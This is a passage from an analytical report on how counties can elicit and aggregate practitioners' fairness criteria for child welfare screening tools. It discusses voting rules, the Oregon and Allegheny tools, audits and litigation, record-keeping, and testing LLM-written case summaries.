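The reply rebuts the claim that fairness metrics are worthless, but it doesn't answer Keddell's central point. She argued that a smaller gap in screening is not a success if it means less protection for Black children in danger, and nobody knows how many such children there are. The before-and-after comparison also assumes that the amount of hidden harm stayed the same. A county can use metrics to compare tools, thresholds and past practice, but it should not use removal records to claim that a tool treats endangered children equally.

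It can, however, find out how much hidden harm would overturn a result. In group D, with equal error rates, the tool misses 30% of the removed children, the same as in group C. Suppose that 50 of the 900 other children in group D were also in danger and nobody noticed. If the tool flagged these 50 at the same rate as the rest of the 900, it caught 10 of them, so it caught 80 of the 150 endangered children in total and missed 47%. If it flagged them at the same rate as the removed children, it still missed 30%. The evaluator can repeat the calculation for different numbers of hidden cases in each group, and ask screeners and investigators which numbers they find believable.

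## Settling disagreement among practitioners

A county that interviews 12 screeners will probably hear support for several fairness criteria that no tool can meet at once. Some of these disagreements will disappear when people look at the records or hear the question again, so the county should separate those from the rest before it counts votes.

### Facts, meanings and values

Two screeners who disagree about whether a tool should put younger children first may simply hold different beliefs about danger. If so, the county can compare removals and hospital injuries by age and show them both the result. Allegheny's hospital data on older children with high scores would be a good place to start. Voting can't settle a factual dispute, and records can settle only some, because they miss hidden harm.

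Other people disagree because they understood the question differently, like the participants who thought that statistical parity meant forcing the numbers to match. The remedy is to ask the question again with figures. One person's answer can also change with the task. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed 40 people connected with a Danish recruitment agency. Most described fairness as treating equally qualified individuals alike, but when asked how they would check a list of 20 recommended candidates, they moved towards comparing groups. Two screeners could therefore seem to disagree only because one was defining fairness and the other was checking a tool.

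People who agree on the facts and the question can still disagree about values. Two screeners may accept that the tool flags 30 of every 100 safe Black families and 20 of every 100 safe White families, but only one would accept missing a few more children in danger to close that gap. An interviewer can often identify such a conflict by asking each screener what evidence would change their mind. If the answer is "none", the county needs a procedure for choosing between their views.

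### Twelve workers and three winners

Suppose 12 workers rank three criteria. Five put equalized odds first, then calibration, then statistical parity. Four put statistical parity first, then calibration, then equalized odds. The other three put calibration first, then statistical parity, then equalized odds.

If the county counts only first choices, equalized odds wins with five votes, although seven of the 12 workers rank it last. A Borda count uses the whole ranking. With m options, a worker gives m − k points to the option in position k, so three options get 2, 1 and 0 points:

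| Workers | Equalized odds | Calibration | Statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 11 |

Calibration wins, and it would also beat either rival in a separate vote, equalized odds by 7 to 5 and statistical parity by 8 to 4. But a runoff would eliminate calibration, which has the fewest first choices. Its three supporters would then move to statistical parity, which would beat equalized odds by 7 to 5. If only first choices counted, equalized odds would win with five. Because the same ballots can produce three different winners, the county should choose the rule before it sees any rankings.

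Majority voting is easy to explain and works well with only two options. With three or more, the Borda count is better at finding a criterion that most people can live with, but its result depends on which options are on the ballot. Suppose the county adds equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates as separate options, and every worker ranks them just below equalized odds. The points now run from 4 to 0, and equalized odds beats calibration by 34 to 29, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three. Head-to-head votes are a useful check because calibration still wins all of them.

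These counts don't measure how strongly people feel. The five supporters of equalized odds may think calibration is nearly as good, or they may think a calibrated tool that wrongly flags far more Black families is intolerable. The county could ask the five how large a gap in false positive rates they would accept, then look for a calibrated tool within that limit. Such a tool may not exist if base rates differ a lot.

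### Talking it through

Deliberation gives people a chance to explain such limits and perhaps to change their minds. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) tested it with 18 people who had no background in AI, using a credit-rating model. Each person first learned about eight metrics in an individual session and ranked their top three. The researchers then split people with similar preferences across three teams of six, though one person did not attend. Each team reviewed the definitions together and had an hour to choose a metric that every member approved.

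The first team eliminated options by majority vote until three members wanted counterfactual fairness and three wanted conditional statistical parity, which requires equal rates of favourable predictions among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as employment. The team settled on conditional statistical parity for the general check and counterfactual fairness for anyone who complained. In the second team, members took turns defending their choices, but nobody changed their mind. They then held a vote that had to be unanimous, and when it wasn't, they combined metrics. Two speakers dominated the third team's debate. That team adopted the same two metrics as the first but gave priority to counterfactual fairness.

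The discussions improved understanding. One participant realised only in the team session how hard it would be to explain a metric based on each person's "neighbours". The agreements are less impressive, because it is easy to combine everyone's favourite metrics if nobody has to show that one model can meet them all. The instruction to reach unanimous approval also encouraged people to add metrics rather than drop them.

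The first team's compromise could still suit a hotline, with the county using a group metric for its yearly evaluation and an individual test when a family contests a decision. Screeners should discuss such options without their supervisors, who might dominate as the two speakers did. Each screener should also rank the criteria privately before and after the discussion. If these rankings hardly change, an apparent consensus may only mean that people stopped arguing.

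### Voting on every decision

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) carried out the fullest trial of voting, working for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. Shops and canteens report surplus food to the nonprofit, its staff choose a recipient organization, and volunteers deliver the food. Staff made these choices by hand, and 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm to help but was unsure how to balance need against driving distance.

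The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organizations. They did not vote on a fairness metric. Instead, the researchers built a model of each person's priorities:

1. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by facts such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. Software estimated how much weight the person gave to each fact.
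2. Participants who continued also wrote their own scoring rule. The 15 who finished every session then saw where the two models disagreed and chose between them. Ten chose the model that the software had learned, and five chose their own rule.
3. For each new donation, the software ranked all eligible recipients according to every participant's model and combined the rankings with a Borda count.
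4. A member of staff saw the top 12 recipients, along with how each group had ranked them, and made the final choice.

Lee and colleagues tested the combined model in a simulation using 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all, fell from 68 under the staff's choices to 42 under the model. The median poverty rate in the areas served rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation accounted for opening hours and the type of food, but not for whether an organization would have accepted the delivery or a volunteer would have made the trip. The researchers compared the combined model only with staff decisions and random choice, so one sensible person's model might have done as well. The nonprofit had not yet started using the system.

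The exercise also cleared up a factual disagreement. Staff had assumed volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and one employee began to question the weight she gave travel time. Participants still differed over values. Staff gave much more weight to travel time and the last donation, while the other groups tended to balance the factors. One volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after seeing how little weight its staff gave poverty and access to food, although she still considered the algorithm fair.

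Almost everyone agreed that votes should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. With three staff members and eight people from recipient organizations, each staff member's vote counted about five times as much as each recipient representative's. The people who ate the food had no vote, and employees of recipient organizations spoke for them. A county that copied this arrangement might give screeners the most power because they know the hotline best, which would leave families with little say about needless visits.

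A hotline would also need to adapt the method, since it handles reports as they arrive and has no list of recipients to rank. It could compare each new report with a fixed set of past ones. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) cites the Borda step as a possible way to govern AI systems built from many people's contributions, but does not test it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how their approach would work when opinion is polarized, as it is likely to be in child welfare.

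### What averaging does to a minority

A simpler method is to average everybody's weights into one scoring rule. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer and Heidari, 2023) finds that this gives a minority less than its share of the disputed decisions, and the shortfall grows as the two sides disagree more.

Suppose seven screeners share one set of weights and five share another. The angle between the two sets measures how much they disagree: at 0° they rank every pair of reports the same way, and at 180° they always disagree. If reports vary evenly in all directions, the five get their way on this share of the disputed pairs:

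| Angle between the two sets of weights | Pairs the five win under averaging |
|---|---|
| 90° | 39% |
| 150° | 29% |
| 170° | 13% |
| 180° | 0% |

The five are 42% of the group. When their weights point directly opposite the majority's (180°), they cancel part of the majority's weights, and the remainder points exactly in the majority's direction.

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose averaging the angles instead. Their rule picks the weights that minimize

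Σ αᵢ · (angle between the chosen weights and group i's weights)²

where αᵢ is group i's share of the voters. In the example, this puts the chosen weights 5/12 of the way from the majority's to the minority's, so the five win 42% of disputed pairs however strongly the two sides disagree. For any number of groups, the researchers prove that each will agree with the resulting ranking on at least its own share of pairs in the long run. The proof also assumes that cases vary evenly in all directions, which hotline reports probably don't, although the rule did well when the researchers tested other patterns.

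They also reanalysed the models of 19 food-rescue participants. The new rule, the Borda count and averaging all gave nearly the same result, because people's weights were fairly similar. Every rule easily passed the researchers' test, but the bar was low, since one person's share of a group of 19 is only about 5%. Their figures imply that the participant whom the result suited least agreed with it on about 58% of pairs, not much better than chance. When the researchers kept only the two factors that divided people most, the lowest agreement fell to about 10% under averaging and 15% under the new rule. It was 30% under a version of the Borda count that reduces people's influence after they get their way.

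Strategic answers can leave a minority worse off. Feffer and Heidari show that if both sides exaggerate their preferences and reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Lee and colleagues considered manipulation nearly impossible in their system because nobody could predict how one model would affect later donations. That seems right for one person among many, but screeners who share an office could agree on their answers beforehand.

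Proportional influence doesn't help much with a strong objection either. If two of the 12 screeners believe that using jail records is wrong, a rule that follows their view on one pair in six doesn't resolve their objection. Before people rank any options, the county should ask which ones they could not accept and why. Objectors should not get a veto, because it could protect a worse existing practice, but officials who overrule such an objection should answer it in writing. Officials should be especially careful when the objectors belong to the group that would be harmed by the errors.

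### Weighting the metrics or reporting several

A county can also include several metrics in the model's training. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, offer eight, formed from three choices: whether to compare individuals or groups, whether to accept existing differences in merit or correct for disadvantage, and whether to count everyone or only people who have the outcome. Each metric is a ratio between two groups, with 1 meaning parity. Stakeholders set the weights w, and the software minimizes

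prediction error − λ · (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈)

where the Rs are the eight ratios and λ sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. The advantage is that people can see what each compromise costs. In one example, the researchers used the Florida COMPAS data to balance two metrics. They assigned public safety advocates a metric that compares Black and White reoffenders with similar records, and civil rights groups one that compares average predictions by race:

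| Weights, safety and civil rights | Safety metric | Civil rights metric | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |

Equal weights favored the civil rights metric, which got 60% of the way from its lowest value to its highest, while the safety metric got only a quarter of the way. Under the 80% rule, the equally weighted model would pass on the civil rights metric and fail on the safety metric. A county should therefore let people negotiate over the results, then choose weights that produce what they agree on.

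These figures should be treated with caution. Rahman and colleagues inferred each group's preferences from published literature and did not ask any advocates. Their accuracy is also suspiciously high, since Jung and colleagues' unconstrained model made errors on 32% of defendants from the same county. Information about the outcome may have leaked into the inputs of Rahman and colleagues' model.

The last option is to report several metrics without choosing among them. To identify suitable metrics for hiring, Kaya and Bogers interviewed 10 recruiters, 16 other agency employees, 9 job seekers and 5 companies, then matched what people wanted to existing metrics. Many wanted the shortlist to reflect the mix of qualified candidates, which is a form of conditional statistical parity. Recruiters said they lose interest further down a list, so another metric measures who appears near the top. Others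 measure the diversity of the list, the share of job seekers whom the system ever recommends, and whether small companies get as many candidates as large ones. Kaya and Bogers have not yet calculated any of these metrics on real recommendations.

A child welfare hotline could report the measure each group cares about: needless visits by race for parents, children wrongly screened out for former foster youth, and removal rates at each score for screeners. This keeps a group's concern visible even when the group is outvoted. But the county still has to choose a model and a threshold, and officials could quote whichever figure looks best. They should say in advance which metrics would make them change the tool and which are only for information.

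### When disagreement is a reason not to automate

All these procedures start from a list of options. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. The 12 workers could rank three criteria without revealing that four of them, or most parents, would rather have no tool, so the options should include "no tool".

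Disagreement alone is a weak argument against automation, because practitioners still disagree when a county drops its tool. Each screener then applies a personal standard, and a family's chance of a visit depends partly on which screener takes the call. People can at least see and challenge a fixed rule.

The case against automation is stronger when the dispute depends on details missing from the records, such as whether a grandmother looks after the children in the evenings. Better aggregation can't supply a fact the tool doesn't have. The case is also stronger when people disagree about whether a visit helps or harms families, since they then disagree about what the tool should do with a high score.

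A county could automate only where the three competing criteria agree. Suppose it builds one version of the tool for each criterion and runs all three on 1,000 past reports. If all three versions flag 150 reports and none flags another 650, the software could suggest a default for those 800. A supervisor would decide the other 200 without a default and record the reason. If the versions disagreed on 700 reports instead of 200, the tool would save little work, and the county would have a good reason not to use it for screening.

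## Getting the criteria into a deployed tool

A county can interview people well and choose its metrics carefully without changing its tool. The fullest evidence on whether frontline views affect deployed tools comes from Oregon and Allegheny County. Oregon built a fairness criterion into its tools, but its analysts seem to have largely chosen it themselves. Allegheny changed its tool when screeners asked for the current allegation to count, but that changed an input rather than a fairness criterion. Neither case shows an agency asking workers what fairness means, turning their answer into a metric, and changing a working tool in response.

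### Oregon's hotline tool

From December 2018 to June 2022, Oregon's screeners used the Safety at Screening Tool, which the state modelled on the AFST. The Oregon tool gave each child two scores from 1 to 4. One reflected the chance of removal within two years if the agency investigated, and the other the chance of a later investigation if the agency closed the report.

Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, explained in a 2019 account of the tool that its research office had consulted academics and settled on "error rate balance", another name for equalized odds. Field staff, supervisors, administrators and lawyers sat on workgroups that advised on the variables, the screen display and who could see the scores. According to the department's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*, 11 screeners also tried the tool first and helped shape the policy, procedure and training for everyone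 else. Neither document describes anyone asking frontline workers what fairness meant.

The office compared four racial groups, which makes six pairs. For each pair it divided the smaller false negative rate by the larger, did the same with the false positive rates, and took the lowest of the 12 ratios as the tool's balance. A balance of 1 means identical error rates. The office then gave each group its own thresholds, with these results for the removal score:

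| Group | Removed children the tool missed, before and after | Other children it wrongly flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 36%, 29% | 15%, 21% |
| Hispanic | 29%, 27% | 19%, 21% |
| Native American | 24%, 30% | 34%, 27% |
| Coded "WA", probably White and Asian | 34%, 30% | 16%, 20% |

The correction raised the balance from 0.43 to 0.76, a success by the office's own measure, while accuracy fell from 81% to 79%. The corrected tool missed fewer Black children but wrongly flagged more of them. The share of all children who scored 3 or 4 rose from 21% to 24%, or about 4,300 more children in the office's test data of 144,166. A Black parent who wanted fewer needless visits might not have called this a fairness correction, while a former foster child might have welcomed it. The state could have shown both of them the table before it chose.

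### How the correction worked

Two of the department's analysts, Purdy and Glass (2020), in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, described a later version of the method in detail. They applied it to a second tool, which predicted whether a child who went home from foster care would return to care within a year. About 17% did. The procedure had five steps:

1. A model estimated each child's chance of returning to care.
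2. The analysts set three thresholds, the same for everyone, which divided the children into four risk scores.
3. They drew a random sample with one homecoming per child. Software then searched for separate thresholds for Black children, Native American children, White children, and a combined group of Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian children.
4. They repeated the search on 200 samples and averaged the thresholds.
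5. They did all this for 101 settings of a weight, w, and kept the setting that gave the best balance at each threshold.

In the third step, the software minimized

(1 − w) · (1 − balance) + w · (share of children whose score changes)

Setting w to 1 keeps everything at the common threshold, while setting it to 0 makes the software optimize for balance regardless of how many scores change. The analysts ended up with weights of 0.17, 0.23 and 0 for the low, average and high thresholds.

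At the high threshold, the common cut-off was a 34.9% chance of returning to care. It became 38.7% for Black children, 37.6% for Native American children, 35.2% for White children and 31.3% for the combined group. A Black child with a 36% chance therefore no longer received the top risk score, while a Hispanic child with a 33% chance now did. The balance at this threshold rose from 0.59 to 0.87. Across all three thresholds, fewer than 5% of scores changed. These results may be somewhat optimistic, since the analysts tuned and tested the thresholds on the same data.

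Here the correction made the tool more lenient towards Black families, the opposite of its effect at the hotline. The same criterion can make a tool harsher or more lenient towards a group, depending on which errors the original model made. People who endorse "equal error rates" in an interview therefore can't foresee the effect, so it seems wise to ask them again once the results are available.

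The correction also made calibration across groups worse, which was mathematically unavoidable. Purdy and Glass acknowledged that staff might respond by considering race when they read a score, and left this problem to staff training.

### Who chose Oregon's criterion

Purdy and Glass credit the choice to a work group and list its members under 30 roles and offices, including child protection workers, supervisors, current and former foster youth, foster parents and a representative for the Indian Child Welfare Act. The list doesn't mention parents with children in care, although the tool was about whether those children should go home.

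Some of the reasons for the choice seem to come from people who know the work. The group wanted a criterion that covered both kinds of error because some children are better off at home and others in care, whereas every loan applicant wants the loan. That requirement ruled out predictive parity and any criterion that equalized only one error rate. Purdy and Glass rejected equal overall accuracy because it can hide unequal error rates. They also considered individual fairness, but worried that two families can have similar allegation histories merely because public reporting is biased.

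The argument against calibration reads more like the analysts' own, since it is about statistical independence and relies on a quotation from a machine-learning paper. The explanation includes no votes, quotations from members or dissenting views, and the research office had already chosen the same criterion for the hotline tool. The work group may have chosen the criterion after a real debate or approved what the analysts recommended.

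There is better evidence of outside influence on a smaller point. Some methods make error rates exactly equal by assigning a few scores at random. Purdy and Glass ruled this out because child welfare stakeholders, who would have to explain scores to families, would not accept a score that depended on chance. Their objection changed how the algorithm worked and left its error rates less equal than they could have been.

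### What became of the tools

In June 2022, the Associated Press article *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reported that hotline workers would stop using the screening tool at the end of that month. The department had paused its pilot of the reunification tool months earlier because of inadequate data, and it never built three other tools it had considered.

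The official reasons for dropping the hotline tool are hard to reconcile. A staff email in May said the change would reduce disparities in who gets investigated. The announcement came weeks after an Associated Press report on racial disparities in the AFST, and after questions from Senator Ron Wyden. But according to Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022), a spokesman denied any link with the media coverage and said biased results were not the reason. He said the score did not fit the state's new screening process, Structured Decision Making, in which workers assess information about the particular family. Both accounts could be true if the state chose the new process to make screening fairer and then found that the old score did not fit it.

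Oregon's experience can't show whether the correction made decisions fairer, because during the rollout the state also merged its district hotlines into one and hired about 70% of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare. According to the research brief, the effect of any single change might be difficult to identify.

Dropping an algorithm doesn't remove the need for a fairness criterion either. Allegheny County DHS cites a California comparison of a predictive model with a Structured Decision Making risk assessment. Of the children in the model's top 7% for risk, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that the manual assessment rated riskiest. The AFST's builders helped run the comparison, which used agency decisions as the outcome and tested a family risk assessment rather than a hotline procedure. Still, an agency that switches to a questionnaire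 should test it for racial gaps, as it would an algorithm.

### Allegheny's review, audit and replies

Before launching the AFST, Allegheny County commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill. They concluded that using the tool was ethically appropriate, subject to their recommendations, and that declining to use the most accurate prediction available would raise ethical problems of its own. The county also held community meetings. Reviews and meetings can expose objections, but a county can complete both without deciding how large a gap in errors would make the tool unacceptable.

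In 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that analyses data on rights abuses, published an audit, *The Devil is in the Details*. They argued that the developers' design choices, such as which records count against a family, were policy choices. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* explains that a family's score could rise because they had used county mental health services for conditions such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The auditors objected that such markers cast "permanent suspicion" on families and give them no recourse.

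HRDAG also lists race among the inputs, which contradicts the county's statement that it left race out. The point about permanence doesn't depend on whether race was an input, and resembles the screeners' early complaint about families who were improving. Auditors and screeners had arrived at much the same criterion, that a family's past shouldn't count against it permanently, and none of the usual group metrics tests for this.

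Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's builders, defended the use of such records in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*. She wrote that parental mental health and substance use are risk factors, and that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, computerized or manual, that leaves them out. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that the AFST is unusual, but it doesn't address Robyn Powell's legal objection. Powell, a law professor, argues in the same article that the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids screening criteria that single out people with disabilities. If Powell is right, manual tools that use these factors have the same legal problem as the AFST.

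The county's longest reply to its critics is its April 2024 review of research on predictive models. In it, the county argues that the AFST has narrowed racial gaps and that the concerns parents and workers raised in the Stapleton workshops "did not appear justified". The county also reasonably points out that the participants had not seen the evidence on those gaps. But several of the concerns were preferences, which such evidence can't prove wrong. For example, some parents would rather see the money go to families, or want more say in how agencies use such tools. The review doesn't cite the ACLU and HRDAG audit.

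Allegheny County DHS says that its screening policies have changed partly because of input from frontline staff. It also reports that, in a 2022 study, some screeners felt the county discounted their feedback. The county planned to train new screeners in how the tool works, give them feedback on their overrides, evaluate the tool's effect on child safety, and perhaps display several risk scores instead of one. Most of these steps would help screeners understand the tool, but none commits the county to asking screeners or families what the tool should achieve.

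### The Hackney case

Andrew and Lauren Hackney have taken the dispute over disability to court. Ward (2024) reports in *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* that both have intellectual disabilities. In October 2021 they took their baby, who was refusing her bottle, to a doctor and then to a hospital, which treated her for dehydration and malnutrition. The county took the baby into custody in November. The Hackneys' lawyer at the time, Robin Frank, told the ABA Journal that a caseworker had said to them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk."

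That remark seems to conflict with the county's rule that no caseworker sees the score. The caseworker may have seen it anyway, heard about it or guessed, or the parents may have misunderstood. Frank filed a complaint with the US Justice Department and said the department opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment.

In February 2024 the couple sued the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors for disability discrimination and violation of their right to due process (WPXI, *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter because they are intellectually disabled*). The county does not comment on pending litigation. The couple filed in a county court, but the case has evidently moved to federal court. In April 2026, the blog of NCCPR, an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals, reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss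 it (NCCPR, 2026). The blog's writer did not know whether the Justice Department was still investigating.

A refusal to dismiss lets the case continue, but it doesn't establish that the county discriminated or that the AFST did. Local coverage of the complaint doesn't mention the tool, and a nurse's report about the parents' disabilities could explain the county's actions without it. But if the case goes to trial, the lawyers may ask what the score was, who saw it and which records raised it. A county that had recorded its reasons for using mental health records could at least answer the last question.

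### A record that somebody can check

Objections are easiest to act on before a county signs a contract. The *Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) provides questions for deciding at that stage whether a project should go ahead at all. They cover the proposed tool's goals and intended use, its social and legal implications, the limits of the data and model, and who will govern it. Agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates helped develop the guidebook. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and seek feedback from its users and the public. The memo doesn't bind counties, but they could easily adopt the same duties.

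A document that connects a person's remark to a change in the software usually seems to be missing. The example below, invented for the county that interviewed 56 people, addresses the complaint about families who have improved.

| Entry | What the county recorded |
|---|---|
| Statement | "They got help and they've been fine for three years. Why are they still a 17?" |
| Who raised it | 7 of 12 screeners and 9 of 20 parents, but none of the 8 former foster youth |
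| Criterion | Old problems should count for less after three years without a new report |
| What it applies to | The score, not the screening decision |
| Metric | Of families who once scored 16 or more and then had three years without a report, the share whose score would fall by at least 3 points if the same allegation came in today |
| Groups | Parents with and without mental health records |
| Tolerance | At least 70% in each group, agreed before the test |
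| First result | 180 of 400 with such records (45%), 300 of 400 without (75%): fail |
| Change | The model counts only the last two years of mental health services |
| Second result | 288 of 400 (72%) and 304 of 400 (76%): pass |
| Cost | The tool misses 31% of the children whom courts later remove, up from 30% |
| Request refused | Six parents wanted no mental health records in the model. The director refused in writing, because the tool would then have missed 36% |
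| Report back | A letter to all 56 people with both results, the cost and the refusal |
| Next round | In two years, or sooner if the model, the label or the default rules change |

The metric keeps the allegation constant because a more serious call today could properly raise the score. The new version passes only narrowly. With 400 families, the 95% confidence interval around 72% runs from about 68% to 76%, so the county should repeat the test when it has more data. The new version also misses ten more children, or one percentage point, for every 1,000 whom courts later remove. The former foster youth never asked for this change, and the county should show them that figure before the new version goes live.

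The most useful part of such a record may be a column for the suggestions the agency refused. It shows who made them and why they were refused, so the next director can reconsider them. The agency should also record who was absent, such as the birth parents missing from Oregon's list.

### Signs that the process has failed

An outsider can often tell from the dates and the paperwork that an elicitation had little chance of changing anything:

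- The developers had finished the model before anyone asked about fairness. Thresholds can still move at that stage, as they did in Oregon, but the label and most of the inputs probably won't.
- Participants could choose only from a list of ready-made metrics. Nobody who picks between equalized odds and calibration will bring up a score that never falls.
- Officials set the tolerance after they had seen the result.
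- The agency can produce a list of participants but not what any of them said.
- Nobody can name one thing that changed, or one request that the agency turned down.

The last sign is not conclusive, because a good elicitation might find that the tool already meets every criterion, in which case nothing should change. The county should then be able to show the test results and say what would have counted as a failure.

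### Whether consultation is only a cover

Critics of consultation go further and argue that it does harm even when the agency listens politely. An agency that has already decided to use a tool can hold meetings, count the attendees, and then say the community helped design it. It can thus use the names of opponents who took part to support a tool they opposed. The participant who suspected that the tools' inventors were behind the Stapleton workshops had this kind of concern.

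The suspicion is reasonable in both cases. Oregon's analysts had already used the criterion on an earlier tool when they presented it as the stakeholders' choice. Allegheny's review of research listed families' wish for more involvement but included no proposal to meet it. Neither fact proves bad faith, since analysts may recommend what they know, and a county may have plans that it doesn't put in a report.

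One argument for taking part in even a limited consultation is that it can improve the tool. If Allegheny's screeners had boycotted their consultation, the model might still leave out the current allegation. Another argument is that workers and parents who stay away leave the choice to developers. These arguments justify asking people for information, but they don't entitle an agency to claim that those people consented.

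A county can make the charge harder to sustain by giving up some control in advance. It could publicly state which results would make it change or suspend the tool, let participants correct the wording of their own statements, and have an outside body keep the record. It could also let participants attach a dissent to any document that mentions them. If officials won't agree to any of this, people have good reason to refuse to take part, and the county shouldn't count their silence as approval.

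### When the tool writes text

Language models change the task because much of what they produce for an agency is text, such as a summary of a hotline call, a condensed version of ten years of case notes or a draft report for the court. A summary has no threshold and flags nobody, so a county can't directly compute a false positive rate for it. Errors in a summary can still cause the same harms as false negatives and false positives. A screener may close a report on a child who needs help if the summary leaves out a danger sign, or send an investigator to a family that doesn't need help if the summary exaggerates one.

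The tone of a case summary can change how caseworkers judge a family. NCCPR describes an experiment in which more than 400 caseworkers in Poland read a summary of a case, written in the voice of either a professional or a family member. The facts were identical, but those who read the professional version reached more negative conclusions about the family. A language model that rewrites a mother's account in the style of a case file could have the same effect on every family it describes. A comparison between racial groups would not reveal this effect, because it would be the same for all races.

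The interviewer therefore needs different materials. Instead of comparing two families with scores, a screener could compare two summaries of the same recorded call and say which is fairer to the family, what is missing and which words go too far. Parents could do the same with summaries of their own files. Their answers might become rules, such as requiring a summary to mention any relative who looks after the children, say who made each allegation, and not state an allegation as fact.

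Some of these rules are easy to test. Suppose the county takes 200 sets of notes that mention a helpful grandmother and makes two copies of each, differing only in names and details that suggest the family's race. Suppose the model then omits the grandmother from 12 summaries (6%) of one version and 24 (12%) of the other. If the two versions are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 0.4 to 11.6 percentage points, so the county would want to test more notes before drawing a firm conclusion. It should also run each set several times, since the same model can summarize the same notes differently.

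The date for asking again also matters more with a language model, because the supplier may replace the model during a contract, whereas Allegheny's developers decide when the AFST changes. The county should record the exact version it tested, and the contract should require notice before any replacement so that staff can repeat the tests first. Screeners should also be able to open the original notes beside the summary, because otherwise they cannot tell what the model left out.
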